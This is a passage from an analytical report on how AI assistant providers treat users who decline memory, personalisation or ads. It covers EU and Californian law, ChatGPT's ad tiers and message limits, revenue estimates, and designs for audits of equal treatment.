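| January 2026 | Share all data for fully personalised ads, or share less for more limited personalisation | "A very good step forward", with monitoring of its effects |

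BEUC's criticism of the November 2024 version shows why adding an option may not be enough. Users could technically refuse full personalisation without paying, but they first had to get past a choice that appeared to have only two answers. The less personalised ads came later in the sequence of screens and were described in unclear, non-neutral language. The design also gave the impression that people could ignore the later steps.

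Meta also announced that some ads in the less personalised version would be unskippable for a few seconds, presumably to recover some of the money it would lose by showing less relevant ads. Having less data makes ads less relevant but does not make them harder to skip, so the wait is closer to an added burden on users than to a benefit they miss by sharing less data.

### Which assistants the Digital Markets Act reaches

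The DMA lists virtual assistants among the types of service the Commission can designate. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not designated any, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper. A European user of ChatGPT or Claude whose message limit was halved for refusing memory would therefore have had to rely on the GDPR.

The DMA partly covers Gemini through Google's other services. The Commission has designated Search, YouTube and Maps, among others, so Google needs consent to combine data from them with a user's Gemini data. In 2023, the Commission decided not to designate Gmail. The DMA therefore protects a user's YouTube history when Google connects it to Gemini, but not their inbox when Google connects only Gmail, although most people would consider the inbox more private. Similarly, Microsoft's Windows and LinkedIn are designated services, but Bing and Edge are not, so Article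 5(2) doesn't stop Microsoft from using Bing data in Copilot without consent.

Suppose Google halved Gemini's message limit for users who refused to connect YouTube. As worded, the DMA's ban on degrading a service would not apply, because Gemini is not a designated service. But Google would still need freely given consent to combine data from the two services, and the lower limit could invalidate that consent. The DMA would not protect users who refused only to let Gemini remember its own chats.

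The yearly limit on repeated requests could matter more in practice. If Google offered Personal Intelligence in the EU and its recurring pop-up covered YouTube or Search data, Google could not keep asking a user who had clearly refused. Whether "Not now" counts as a refusal is debatable, and Google would have reason to argue that it doesn't.

### California's exception for the value of data

California's Consumer Privacy Act bans penalties more directly. A business may not retaliate against consumers for using their rights under the law, including by denying a service, charging a different price or providing "a different level or quality of goods or services". A lower message limit fits that last description well.

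However, users are protected only when they exercise a right the law gives them. They can ask a business to show, correct or delete their personal information, to stop selling it or sharing it for certain advertising, and to limit some uses of sensitive information. They have no general right to stop a company from personalising its own service with information it collected itself. A user who asks the provider to delete their saved memories is therefore protected, but one who only turns memory off may not be. A provider that halved the limit for both would at most be breaking the rule for the user who asked for deletion.

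Under a broad exception, a business may offer a different price or quality if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data to the business. It may also pay people to share data if they opt in and the terms are not unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious.

The state's regulations give the example of a streaming service that lets only its $5-a-month subscribers opt out of the sale of their data. This is discriminatory unless the $5 is reasonably related to the data's value to the service. In another example, an online bookseller stops showing a customer pop-up coupons after they ask it to delete their information, which is discriminatory unless the coupons' value is reasonably related to the data's value. A business that can't produce a good-faith estimate of the data's value may not offer different terms.

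Suppose the memories an assistant stores about a user are worth 50 cents a month to its provider, and the provider sells an extra 50 messages a day for $8 a month. If the user deletes the memories and loses 50 messages a day, the penalty is worth 16 times as much as the data, which would be very hard to defend. If the memories brought in $8 a month from advertisers, the provider would have a much better case.

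Under the EDPB's test of equivalence, the second figure would not justify the lower limit, because the limit still isn't a consequence of the lack of data. The EDPB also rejects treating personal data as a commodity to trade. European companies can consider lost revenue when justifying a fee, but they must also consider whether the fee leaves users a free choice. In California, the more a company earns from someone's data, the larger the penalty it can lawfully impose on them for withholding it, so users have the least protection where companies have the most to gain from pressing them to share.

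Some other states have narrower exceptions. Virginia's privacy law also bans discrimination against people who use their rights, but it doesn't oblige a company to provide a service that requires data the company doesn't have. This exception lets a company withhold memory-based personalisation from users who decline memory, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them a lower message limit. Virginia also allows different terms in genuine loyalty programmes, so a company could try to present memory as part of one.

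### What may change in Europe

In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, a gatekeeper would need specific and separate consent to combine data across services, including to train AI. The draft would also restrict repeated requests for consent. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded. The final version was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement*, but had apparently not appeared by early December.

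The EDPB has also promised guidelines on consent or pay that would cover more than large platforms. Contentpass (2025), a company that sells such systems to publishers, complained in October 2025 that the long wait had left the rest of the market uncertain. A June 2026 copy of the EDPB's *Consent* page still listed the 2024 opinion and no such guidelines. For now, smaller assistant providers have to work out for themselves how much of the opinion applies to them.

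The proposed changes to the GDPR could matter more than either set of guidelines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes a new article on using personal data for AI. A 2026 discussion note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes the article as covering the "development and operation" of AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. Reusing a customer's past chats to answer a new question looks like operation, while training is part of development.

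In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states' latest draft explicitly opposed this article. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes this version as allowing AI to be trained on personal data when this is in a company's legitimate interest, with a right to object.

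The privacy group noyb reads the text much more broadly, arguing in *AI* (2026) that companies could presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process personal data "in the context of AI", whether to train a product or to use one. It adds that the promised safeguards only refer to existing duties. As a campaign group, noyb has reason to stress the worst outcome. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states see the changes as clarifying the legal ground while keeping "appropriate safeguards". But even a modest presumption would make it easier for companies to run memory without asking users.

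The proposal would indirectly weaken the position of users who decline, because it would make Recital 42 less useful even without changing it. If a provider no longer relied on consent for memory, a user who lost half their messages for objecting could rely only on the duty of fairness, as interpreted by a regulator. Sensitive data might still require consent, and the DMA would still require gatekeepers to obtain it before combining data across services.

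According to Rudl, the member states also rejected the Commission's plan for a single browser setting that would tell websites whether they may track the user. They would instead stop websites from repeating a cookie request for four months after the user accepts or refuses. Germany wanted three months, with exceptions. The cookie rule would not cover an assistant's requests to turn on memory, but a similar rule for assistants would stop providers from benefiting by asking until the user gives in.

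None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its position before negotiations with the member states can start, and Rudl reported that it expected to agree on one in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from a Swedish business federation, reported in December that Parliament's talks had paused over divisions within its largest political group.

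## Advertising and the limits on ad-free use

ChatGPT's Free plan gives fewer messages to users who refuse all ads, a real case of the kind of limit imagined in the previous section. These users may also lose some tools. Those who accept ads but decline personalised ones keep the full service, at least under OpenAI's published terms.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the arrival of ads in 31 European countries in late August. By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

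### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

ChatGPT shows ads in a labelled box below the answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The ads are contextual, because the software that picks them always uses the current conversation, along with the user's general location and language. If ad personalisation is on, the software may also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that personalisation is on by default wherever OpenAI offers it.

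A contextual ad in a chat can draw on far more information than one beside a news article. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), written partly for advertisers, points out that users explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". A user who wants help choosing a sofa may mention their budget, the size of their flat and the divorce that made them move. Turning off personalisation stops the ad software from using other conversations, but not the current one. Someone who starts a new chat for each subject therefore gives the software less information than someone who keeps one thread going for months.

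OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It says that advertisers never see anyone's chats, only totals such as views and clicks, and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Zoltan notes that nobody outside the company can verify this last claim.

OpenAI also receives information from advertisers, including what people buy from them. It promises to stop using other chats, ad history and topics when a user turns personalisation off, but it doesn't mention purchases. Keeping ads out of health conversations doesn't stop advertisers' websites from sending OpenAI health-related information. Zoltan describes a test of American telehealth websites in which OpenAI's measurement pixel, a piece of code that advertisers add to their own pages, sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

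### Refusing personalisation and refusing ads

ChatGPT's ad controls include two switches, "Personalize ads" and "Past chats and memory". A user who turns off "Past chats and memory" can still keep some tailoring based on the ads they have viewed or hidden. To see no ads, they need a different plan or the Ads-Free option.

| Choice | What ads can draw on | Stated cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Current chat, location, language, past chats, memory, reactions to ads | None |
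| Personalised ads with "Past chats and memory" off | The same, without past chats and memory | Ads may be less relevant |
| Personalisation off | Current chat, location, language | Ads may be less relevant |
| Ads-Free (Free plan only) | No ads | Fewer messages; tools such as image generation or deep research may be unavailable |
| Plus | No ads | $20 a month in the US |

ChatGPT's ad switches are separate from its main memory setting, so a user can let it remember a nut allergy for recipes without letting it use the allergy to choose ads. Google's Keep activity setting doesn't separate purposes in this way. ChatGPT's default still favours the advertiser, because someone who wanted memory for better answers also gets ads based on it unless they find the ad switches and turn them off.

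On these terms, refusing ad personalisation carries no penalty. The user gives up only more relevant ads, which many people won't miss. The limits on Ads-Free are harder to classify, because a comparison with the generic service holds the provider's costs constant but not its income. A user without ads brings in less money, so the lower limits mean that the user in effect gives up messages in exchange for having no ads. Whether that exchange is fair depends on how much income OpenAI loses.

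Some people object to any use of their conversations for advertising. Refusing personalisation doesn't prevent this, because contextual ads still use the current conversation. They can choose Ads-Free, pay for Plus or use Temporary Chat, which shows no ads. OpenAI mentions no lower message limit for temporary chats, so a person willing to give up their chat history can apparently avoid ads and keep the ordinary limits. This is inconvenient for everyday use but suits a single conversation, such as one about an engagement ring.

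### Going ad-free and coming back

To go ad-free, a Free user opens Settings and selects "Ads controls", "Change plan to go ad-free" and then "Reduce message limits". The user then sees a notice that ads allow for more access, and confirms the change.

The label is more candid about what users give up than most consent screens, but it leaves out the absence of ads, which is why people choose the option. "No ads, fewer messages" would describe both. A bigger problem is that OpenAI doesn't state how many messages either version allows. Unless the prompt gives those numbers, users can't tell whether they would notice the difference until they reach the limit.

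When that happens, ChatGPT may display a banner with two options, "Upgrade" and "Show ads". Selecting "Show ads" returns the user to the ordinary Free plan. Turning ads off takes five steps in the settings, but turning them back on from the banner takes one tap. Someone halfway through rewriting a job application due that evening will probably tap "Show ads", whatever they decided about advertising a month earlier.

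Telling people how they can continue is useful, and some will welcome the offer. But because Ads-Free users have lower limits, they see the offer more often, and accepting it once undoes their choice, as with Google's repeated pop-ups. A fairer banner would show when the limit resets and let users accept ads for the rest of the day only.

Go subscribers can't use Ads-Free, although they pay $8 a month in the US. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported at launch that they could, but OpenAI now restricts the option to the Free plan. A Go subscriber who wants no ads has to pay another $12 a month for Plus or cancel. People who bought Go reasonably assuming that a paid plan has no ads therefore have fewer ways to avoid them than Free users do.

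OpenAI promises that it will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a free option "with additional limits". The promise sets no minimum amount of use for that option, so OpenAI could keep it while cutting Ads-Free to a handful of messages a day.

It is also hard to tell how users feel about the arrangement. OpenAI called the early results encouraging in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), citing low ad dismissal rates. But dismissing an ad removes only that ad, so people who dislike advertising have little reason to do it. The share of Free users who choose Ads-Free would be better evidence, especially alongside the share of those who later return through the banner.

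### The European terms

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, applies in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. It sets out three arrangements for the Free plan. OpenAI relies on the user's consent for personalised ads, which can use past chats, reactions to ads and information from advertisers. It relies on legitimate interest for generic ads, which use only limited information, such as the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. The third is a free option with no ads and "additional limits".

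Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that the policy doesn't explain what those limits are. Europeans could easily miss the option, because OpenAI mentioned only the paid plans when it told them how to avoid ads.

ChatGPT users who refuse personalised ads still see generic ones. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported that OpenAI would show ads only to users who had opted in, but the opt-in covers only personalisation. Users who refuse are still treated better than under Meta's first pay-or-consent model, since they can refuse tracking without paying or losing messages. This is close to the free version with less intrusive ads that the EDPB recommended.

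The third arrangement is the weak point. Generic ads don't depend on consent, so a user who goes ad-free and loses messages would struggle to rely on the GDPR's rule against detriment. They could instead object to the generic ads under the GDPR's absolute right to object to direct marketing, but it is debatable whether an ad chosen based on the current chat counts as direct marketing. Even if the objection succeeded, OpenAI might respond by moving the user to Ads-Free. Cornelißen stressed in August that the policy sets out OpenAI's own view of its legal position, not a regulator's or a court's.

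Personalised ads have not yet begun in most of the region. On 6 December Zoltan still described them as unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland, where ads are based on the current chat, location and language. OpenAI has published its terms for consent but has not yet asked most Europeans to agree. Whether that request is fair will depend on a consent screen they have not yet seen.

It is less clear whether personalised ads are available in the UK. OpenAI's European policy covers the UK, but the company doesn't list it among the places where these ads are unavailable. If British users can get them, OpenAI needs their consent under its own policy, so the switch would have to be off by default.

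### Meta AI, Copilot and Claude

Other companies have made different choices about ads. The table follows Zoltan, who checked the companies' help and news pages in early December.

| Assistant | Ads in the chat | What chats are used for | The user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | No | Targeting ads on Facebook and Instagram, except for topics Meta lists as sensitive | No switch |
| Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat informs ads; personalised ads can also use chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | "Allow ads personalization" |
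| Claude | No | Not used for ads | None needed |

Meta uses chats with Meta AI to target ads on its other apps, though the chats themselves contain no ads. A user who asks about hiking may later see ads for boots on Instagram, and has no setting to prevent this. Keeping WhatsApp out of Meta's Accounts Center, which links a person's accounts, limits the targeting, but the only way to avoid it entirely is to stop using Meta AI. Meta doesn't use chats for ads in the EU, the UK or South Korea, so it can evidently run the assistant without doing so.

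Meta users who decline personalisation cannot compare what they receive with a generic service, because Meta does not offer them one. ChatGPT users who reach the lower limit on ad-free use can at least complain about that limit.

Copilot's setting is similar to ChatGPT's "Personalize ads" switch. When users turn that switch off, ChatGPT stops using older chats and memories to choose ads, but it still shows ads based on the current conversation.

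Anthropic promised in February that Claude would stay ad-free, and Axios noted that the promise came alongside a Super Bowl commercial that appeared to mock OpenAI's plans. As long as Anthropic keeps the pledge, Claude users don't have to choose whether to accept ads. Free use still has limits, because a company without ads has to pay for its free users from other income. The pledge covers only advertising and doesn't change Claude's memory, which remains on by default.

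### Whether the lower limits match the lost income

OpenAI justifies the limits by saying that the Free and Go plans require expensive infrastructure, which ads help to pay for. A user who removes the ads uses the same computers but contributes less towards them, so it seems fair to give them less. This argument applies particularly well to message limits, because an extra message partly pays for itself only if it gives OpenAI another chance to show an ad.

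Advertising revenue per user gives an estimate of how much income OpenAI loses when someone goes ad-free. At the end of August, OpenAI reported that ads were bringing in money at a pace of $1 billion a year and that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. That is about 8 cents per user per month. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer put the annual pace at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, which is an unusually good day for advertising. With 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is about 14 cents per user per month.

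This average understates the revenue from each person who sees ads, because the count of weekly users includes subscribers to ad-free plans, teenagers and people in countries without ads. If a third of weekly users saw ads, each would bring in about 42 cents a month. Americans probably bring in several times the average, since advertisers usually pay more to reach people in rich countries.

Ad income also varies with what people use ChatGPT for. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* cites OpenAI's estimate that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". If those users generated all the ad income, each would bring in about 69 cents a month and other users nothing. A student who only practises French grammar and declines ads would then lose messages to replace income that OpenAI would not have received anyway.

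To judge the limits, let *r* be the monthly ad income that OpenAI loses when a user chooses Ads-Free, and *s* the computing cost that the lower limits save. Some Ads-Free users will also become frustrated and upgrade, so let *u* be the extra subscription income per Ads-Free user, after the cost of serving the people who upgrade. The limits match the lost income when

*s* + *u* ≈ *r*

If the left side is larger, OpenAI earns more from a user who refuses ads than from one who accepts them, and the funding argument cannot justify limits this strict.

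Suppose the limits prevent an average of 100 messages and five images per Ads-Free user each month. If a message costs OpenAI 0.1 cents and an image costs 2 cents, it saves 20 cents per user. Suppose also that the limits lead one Ads-Free user in a hundred to upgrade to Plus, and that OpenAI keeps half of the $20 monthly price after costs. That adds 10 cents per Ads-Free user, for a total of 30 cents. If OpenAI loses 14 cents per user by not showing ads, the limits would be worth about twice as much to it as the ads. If it loses 42 cents, the limits would be too lenient to make up the loss. The costs and the upgrade rate are invented, and modest changes to them would reverse the result.

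OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing both sets of limits, the cost of a typical message and image, and the ad income per Free user in each country. It would also have to count only the messages that the limits prevent, because a person who never reaches the limit saves the company nothing. The best estimate of *r* would come from the ad income that users brought in before they switched. People who take five steps to avoid ads probably didn't click on many, so losing them may cost less than losing average users.

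OpenAI could object that the average cost of a message understates the burden at busy times, when one person's free message can slow down somebody else's. This is a good reason for tighter limits during those hours, but a weaker one for removing image generation when demand is low.

Ads currently supply only a small part of OpenAI's income. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the total at about $50 billion a year, of which ads make up roughly 4% at their pace before the holidays and 6% at their Cyber Monday pace. Ads help to fund free access, as OpenAI claims, but without them the company would lose less than one month's income over a year.

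That could change quickly. Digiday reports that OpenAI has projected $102 billion of ad revenue by 2030. With today's number of users, that would be about $7 per user per month, roughly fifty times the recent average. The same funding argument would then support far stricter limits on Ads-Free, or a substantial charge to remove ads.

OpenAI doesn't currently sell ad removal on its own. A Go subscriber can remove ads by paying an extra $12 a month for Plus, which also includes other benefits. Even so, $12 is more than eight times what a subscriber would bring in from ads at ten times the worldwide average of 14 cents. Card fees make very small monthly charges impractical, but an annual payment would avoid this problem.

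The funding argument also leaves open whether the ads need to be personalised. OpenAI gives users the same limits whether or not they accept personalisation, which suggests either that using past chats to personalise ads adds little to its income or that it is willing to accept the loss. OpenAI could estimate the difference by comparing ad income per user in EEA countries, where every ad is contextual, with that in similarly wealthy countries where personalisation is on by default, allowing for differences in advertising prices. If the difference were small, OpenAI could make personalised ads opt-in everywhere without losing much of the money that pays for free access.

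## How equal treatment could be checked and required

OpenAI tells users that going ad-free means fewer messages, but most penalties for declining personalisation would be harder to notice. A user who gets a slightly worse meal plan can't tell whether the cause is missing data, a weaker model or chance. An outside auditor could find out by running many otherwise identical accounts, opting in to personalisation on some and declining it on others.

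### An audit with three groups of accounts

Suppose an auditor opens 60 accounts with one assistant, all on the same plan and in the same country. Each belongs to an invented user with a job, a diet and a few weeks of past conversations. The auditor picks 20 accounts at random to accept personalisation and 20 to decline it. The last 20 have personalisation off but never see the prompt to accept or decline it. All 60 then send the same new tasks.

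Random assignment matters because real people who decline may differ from those who accept. They may ask harder questions, for example, and get worse answers for that reason. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, solved a similar problem on the social network X. They ran 1,120 accounts with AI agents that followed 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, while the researchers varied the age, gender or location that X could see. They estimated

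Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*]

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, *π* is the persona's way of behaving, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two values of the signal. In an audit of an assistant, the signal would be the user's answer to the request.

On X, changing a signal had little effect on average but noticeable effects for some personas, in different directions. An auditor who tested only one kind of user, or reported only the average, could therefore miss a penalty that affects some users who decline.

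| What to record | How | What a worse result for decliners could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Graders score answers without seeing the group | Missing data or a weaker service |
| Refusals | Count refusals of harmless requests | Stricter checks or missing context |
| Speed | Time each full answer | Lower priority |
| Model version | Note the name shown and ask fixed test questions | An older or cheaper model |
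| Message limits | Send messages until the assistant stops | A penalty |
| Available tools | Try each one | Bundling, if the tool doesn't need the data |
| Repeated prompts | Count them over several weeks | Pressure to accept |

An auditor needs few statistics to check whether decliners get the same limits and tools as other users. If all 20 decliners lose file uploads and nobody else does, the auditor has found a penalty. Differences in refusals are harder to interpret. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre wary of strict regulation, argues that assistants often refuse harmless requests because they lack context. Its paper *The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI* says personalisation should reduce such mistakes. A nurse who asks about a drug overdose, for example, might get an answer only if the assistant has a record of their job.

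When an assistant refuses a request from a user who declined personalisation, an auditor can test whether it only lacked context by adding the missing fact to the user's message. If the assistant then answers, missing context was probably the only reason for the refusal. If it still refuses, but answers the same message from a user who accepted personalisation, the missing fact can't be the reason.

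### Separating the penalty from the forgone gain

Comparing accepters with decliners gives only the total gap, *P* − *D*. Let *N* be the score for accounts that were never asked. The gap then has three parts:

*P* − *D* = (*P* − *G*) + (*G* − *N*) + (*N* − *D*)

In the earlier example, where *P* = 82, *G* = 75 and *D* = 70, the penalty was 5 points. If never-asked accounts score 72, everyone without personalisation loses 3 points, and people who said no lose a further 2. Equal scores for decliners and never-asked users would rule out a penalty for refusing, but the provider might still be neglecting both groups.

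An auditor can easily get accounts whose users have never been asked to connect their data, at least until the first pop-up asks them. Comparable accounts are much harder to get for memory in Gemini or Claude, which is on from the start. The auditor would need the provider to leave memory off for a random sample of new users without telling them they lacked it.

An auditor can estimate *G* through an API, which lets developers send questions to a model without using the consumer app. The auditor writes a good general prompt with no user information and adds tools that cost no more than the app's. Because *G* is the best service possible at that cost, it must be at least as good as any version the auditor builds. If the API version scores 74 and decliners get 70 on the same tasks, the penalty is at least 4 points, provided that the costs match.

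Laboratory tests can separately estimate the gain that users forgo by declining personalisation. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared models with and without added memory software on tasks that depended on earlier ones. The average progress score was 0.316 with the best memory system and 0.238 without memory. No provider was penalising anyone in these tests, so the difference reflects what memory contributed. However, every memory system completed fewer than 1.5% of the tasks on a first attempt, and memory may help more or less with everyday requests.

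The choice of audit tasks can create an apparent penalty for users who decline personalisation. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), four models without memory each answered fewer than 3% of 1,000 questions about facts that users had mentioned earlier. If one audit task in 20 needs such a fact and decliners succeed at 80% of the others, their overall success rate falls to 76% even if the assistant treats them no worse than other users. The auditor should report these tasks separately from ones like translating a paragraph, where the user's history shouldn't matter.

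### What auditors have measured so far

No published audit appears to have compared all three groups on an assistant. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) came closest in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put questions from nine standard tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounts with personalisation turned off, and to the closest matching models through the API. All seven systems they tested were less accurate in the app, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

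This gap may not be a penalty for declining, because none of the accounts had personalisation on and people who accept it may lose just as much. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the app and the API used exactly the same model. When they added approximate copies of the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, barely changed (from 6.5 to 6.4 points).

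*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests auditing a home-made copy of a chatbot when researchers lack the access or money to test the original, and gives the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo as a suitable case. A copy can help estimate what a generic service could achieve, but it can't show how the provider treats users who decline personalisation, so auditors should be careful about treating it as equivalent to the real product.

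*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared API answers with those that 800 people got from their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The data appear to come from the same exercise as the cuisine and haircut results. When asked to recommend companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% in real accounts. This difference shows why an audit needs realistic accounts, but it can't be attributed to memory alone because the users differed in many other ways. The researchers asked companies to share anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles, which auditors could use instead of inventing users.

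European regulators already require audits of a similar choice. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that users could easily find and change the setting. YouTube's auditors also checked that changing it altered the recommendations. None of the checks the paper describes assessed the quality of the version without profiling.

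TikTok's auditors admitted they couldn't establish whether the setting had worked throughout the period, and the company received a negative conclusion. Other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. If admitting the limits of a test leads to a worse result, auditors have a reason to look less closely.

Audits of Californian privacy choices mostly check whether data stops flowing. *PrivAudit* (2026) compares websites' cookies under six privacy configurations. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) found that websites kept loading advertising resources and setting advertising cookies after users opted out. Neither would detect a provider that respected a user's refusal but gave that user a worse service.

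An audit of marketing calls and messages offers a more useful design. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) compares an opt-out group, *O*, with a control group, *C*, before and after the opt-out:

(*O*_after − *C*_after) − (*O*_before − *C*_before)

An auditor could have half the accepting accounts withdraw midway and apply the same formula to their success rates. If the accounts that withdrew drop from 82% to 70% while the others drop from 82% to 80%, 10 of the 12 points are due to withdrawal. The other 2 affected both groups, perhaps because the provider changed the model. The test would also show whether providers treat people who withdraw worse than people who refused at the start.

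### How many tasks the audit needs

A common rule for comparing two success rates is that each group needs about

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent tasks, where *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a drop from 80% to 77%, *n* = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800. Three groups need about 8,500 tasks in total. Detecting a drop of one point would take 25,600 tasks per group.

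Asking 284 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 2,840 different ones, because an assistant that fails a tax question once will probably fail it again. If *ρ* is the correlation between repeated results on the same question, *m* attempts give as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. In the tests by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, two attempts at the same question through the app were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. At a success rate of 80%, that implies a correlation of about 0.84. Ten attempts at one question then give only as much information as about 1.2 independent questions, and ten attempts at all 284 give as much as about 330.

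Giving every group the same questions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. With the same correlation, the auditor might need fewer than 500 questions instead of 2,800 if declining affects the answers to all questions about equally. The reduction is smaller if declining worsens answers on only a few kinds of task, so planning for 2,800 is safer.

An audit also needs enough accounts in each group, because similar accounts may score differently. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran 200 questions three times on each of three similar ChatGPT accounts, which scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. Chance could explain these differences, but the spread is as large as the three-point effect an auditor might be looking for. If accounts really vary this much (a standard deviation of 1.83 points), an auditor would need about six accounts per group (16 × 1.83² / 3², the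 equivalent rule for averages), however many questions each account answers.

If the auditor tests accepters one week and decliners the next, a model update in between can look like a penalty for declining. Wang, Baumann and colleagues avoided this by having their software wait until every session was ready and then send the same question to all of them within seconds. An update during the audit then affects both groups at the same time, unless the provider releases it to some accounts first. But the audit's result is still an average of the two versions, and the auditor needs a full new sample to draw a conclusion about the new one.

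*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 API connections over more than four months. The researchers detected 37 changes, or roughly one per connection every 20 months. They probably missed smaller changes because they used a strict threshold. Consumer apps may also change more often. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that many updates happen silently, so recording the model's name isn't enough. Repeating a fixed set of test questions daily would help detect these updates.

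Speed is therefore an advantage, but auditors can't send unlimited questions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 every three hours to avoid overloading the providers, and at that pace 2,800 tasks take more than two days. They also warn that providers' terms may restrict automated use of the apps. Legal protection for responsible auditors would cost the public very little and make these tests much easier to repeat.

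### The case for strict rules and the case for flexible ones

In their brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Sampson and Bogen argue that users need control over how providers use their information, as well as over whether providers hold it. Someone might tell an assistant about an illness to learn about treatments, but not want that information to affect ads or unrelated answers. Sampson and Bogen add that nobody can manage such choices well across dozens or hundreds of services, so controls alone won't protect people. Paying for an assistant won't necessarily help either, because a company that depends on subscriptions also wants to know its customers well enough to keep them.

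Some people expect personalisation to reinforce stereotypes. For example, an assistant that simplifies its English for a user might also suggest less ambitious careers. The evidence is mixed. It shows little tailoring by race in real accounts, but more cautious advice for users who disclose autism.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes the opposing case in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. It argues that people need practical help as well as formal choices to be autonomous. People have limited attention, and an assistant that remembers their diet and writing style leaves more of it for decisions they care about. Constant permission requests would use up that attention, though Google's repeated pop-ups do too.

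ITIF also warns that strict rules can protect the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. It cites research linking the GDPR to lower venture investment in European start-ups and greater market concentration, and notes that companies have delayed some AI features in Europe. These are real drawbacks, but the research concerns the GDPR as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a narrow rule against penalising users who decline.

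ICLE argues that personalisation depends on trust. Buyers of used cars pay less when they can't tell good cars from bad ones, and assistant users who can't check how a provider handles their data may similarly hold back even from honest providers. ICLE therefore supports standard disclosures, limits on using data for unexpected purposes, and voluntary certification with independent checks. It opposes compulsory audits of a model's internals or performance, which it considers intrusive and burdensome. Its headline estimate, that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI, doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from that of the AI itself.

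The two sides agree more about how to treat users who refuse personalisation than about regulation in general. ITIF wants users to be able to delete memories and opt out where feasible, and ICLE and CDT both want limits based on purpose. ITIF's central principle is to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". A rule against giving users who decline a needlessly worse service fits that principle, because it restricts an outcome and leaves providers free to personalise for everyone who agrees. The two sides mainly disagree about whether providers should have to prove that they treat users who decline fairly before anyone has shown unfair treatment.

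### Comparing six policies

| Policy | What it would fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by default | Personalisation without agreement | Worse service for decliners | Some users miss a feature they would like |
| Separate choices by purpose | Having to accept ads or training to get better answers | Penalties after a refusal | More decisions |
| Ban on bundling | Loss of features that don't need the data | Gradual neglect of the generic service | More combinations of settings |
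| Minimum generic service | Needlessly weak models, low limits and neglect | Disputes over what is generic | Maintaining a good second version |
| Published comparisons | Ignorance of the gap | The gap, unless publicity reduces it | Repeated testing |
| Processing on the device | The provider's access to stored data | Flattery and other influence | Capable phones or weaker models |

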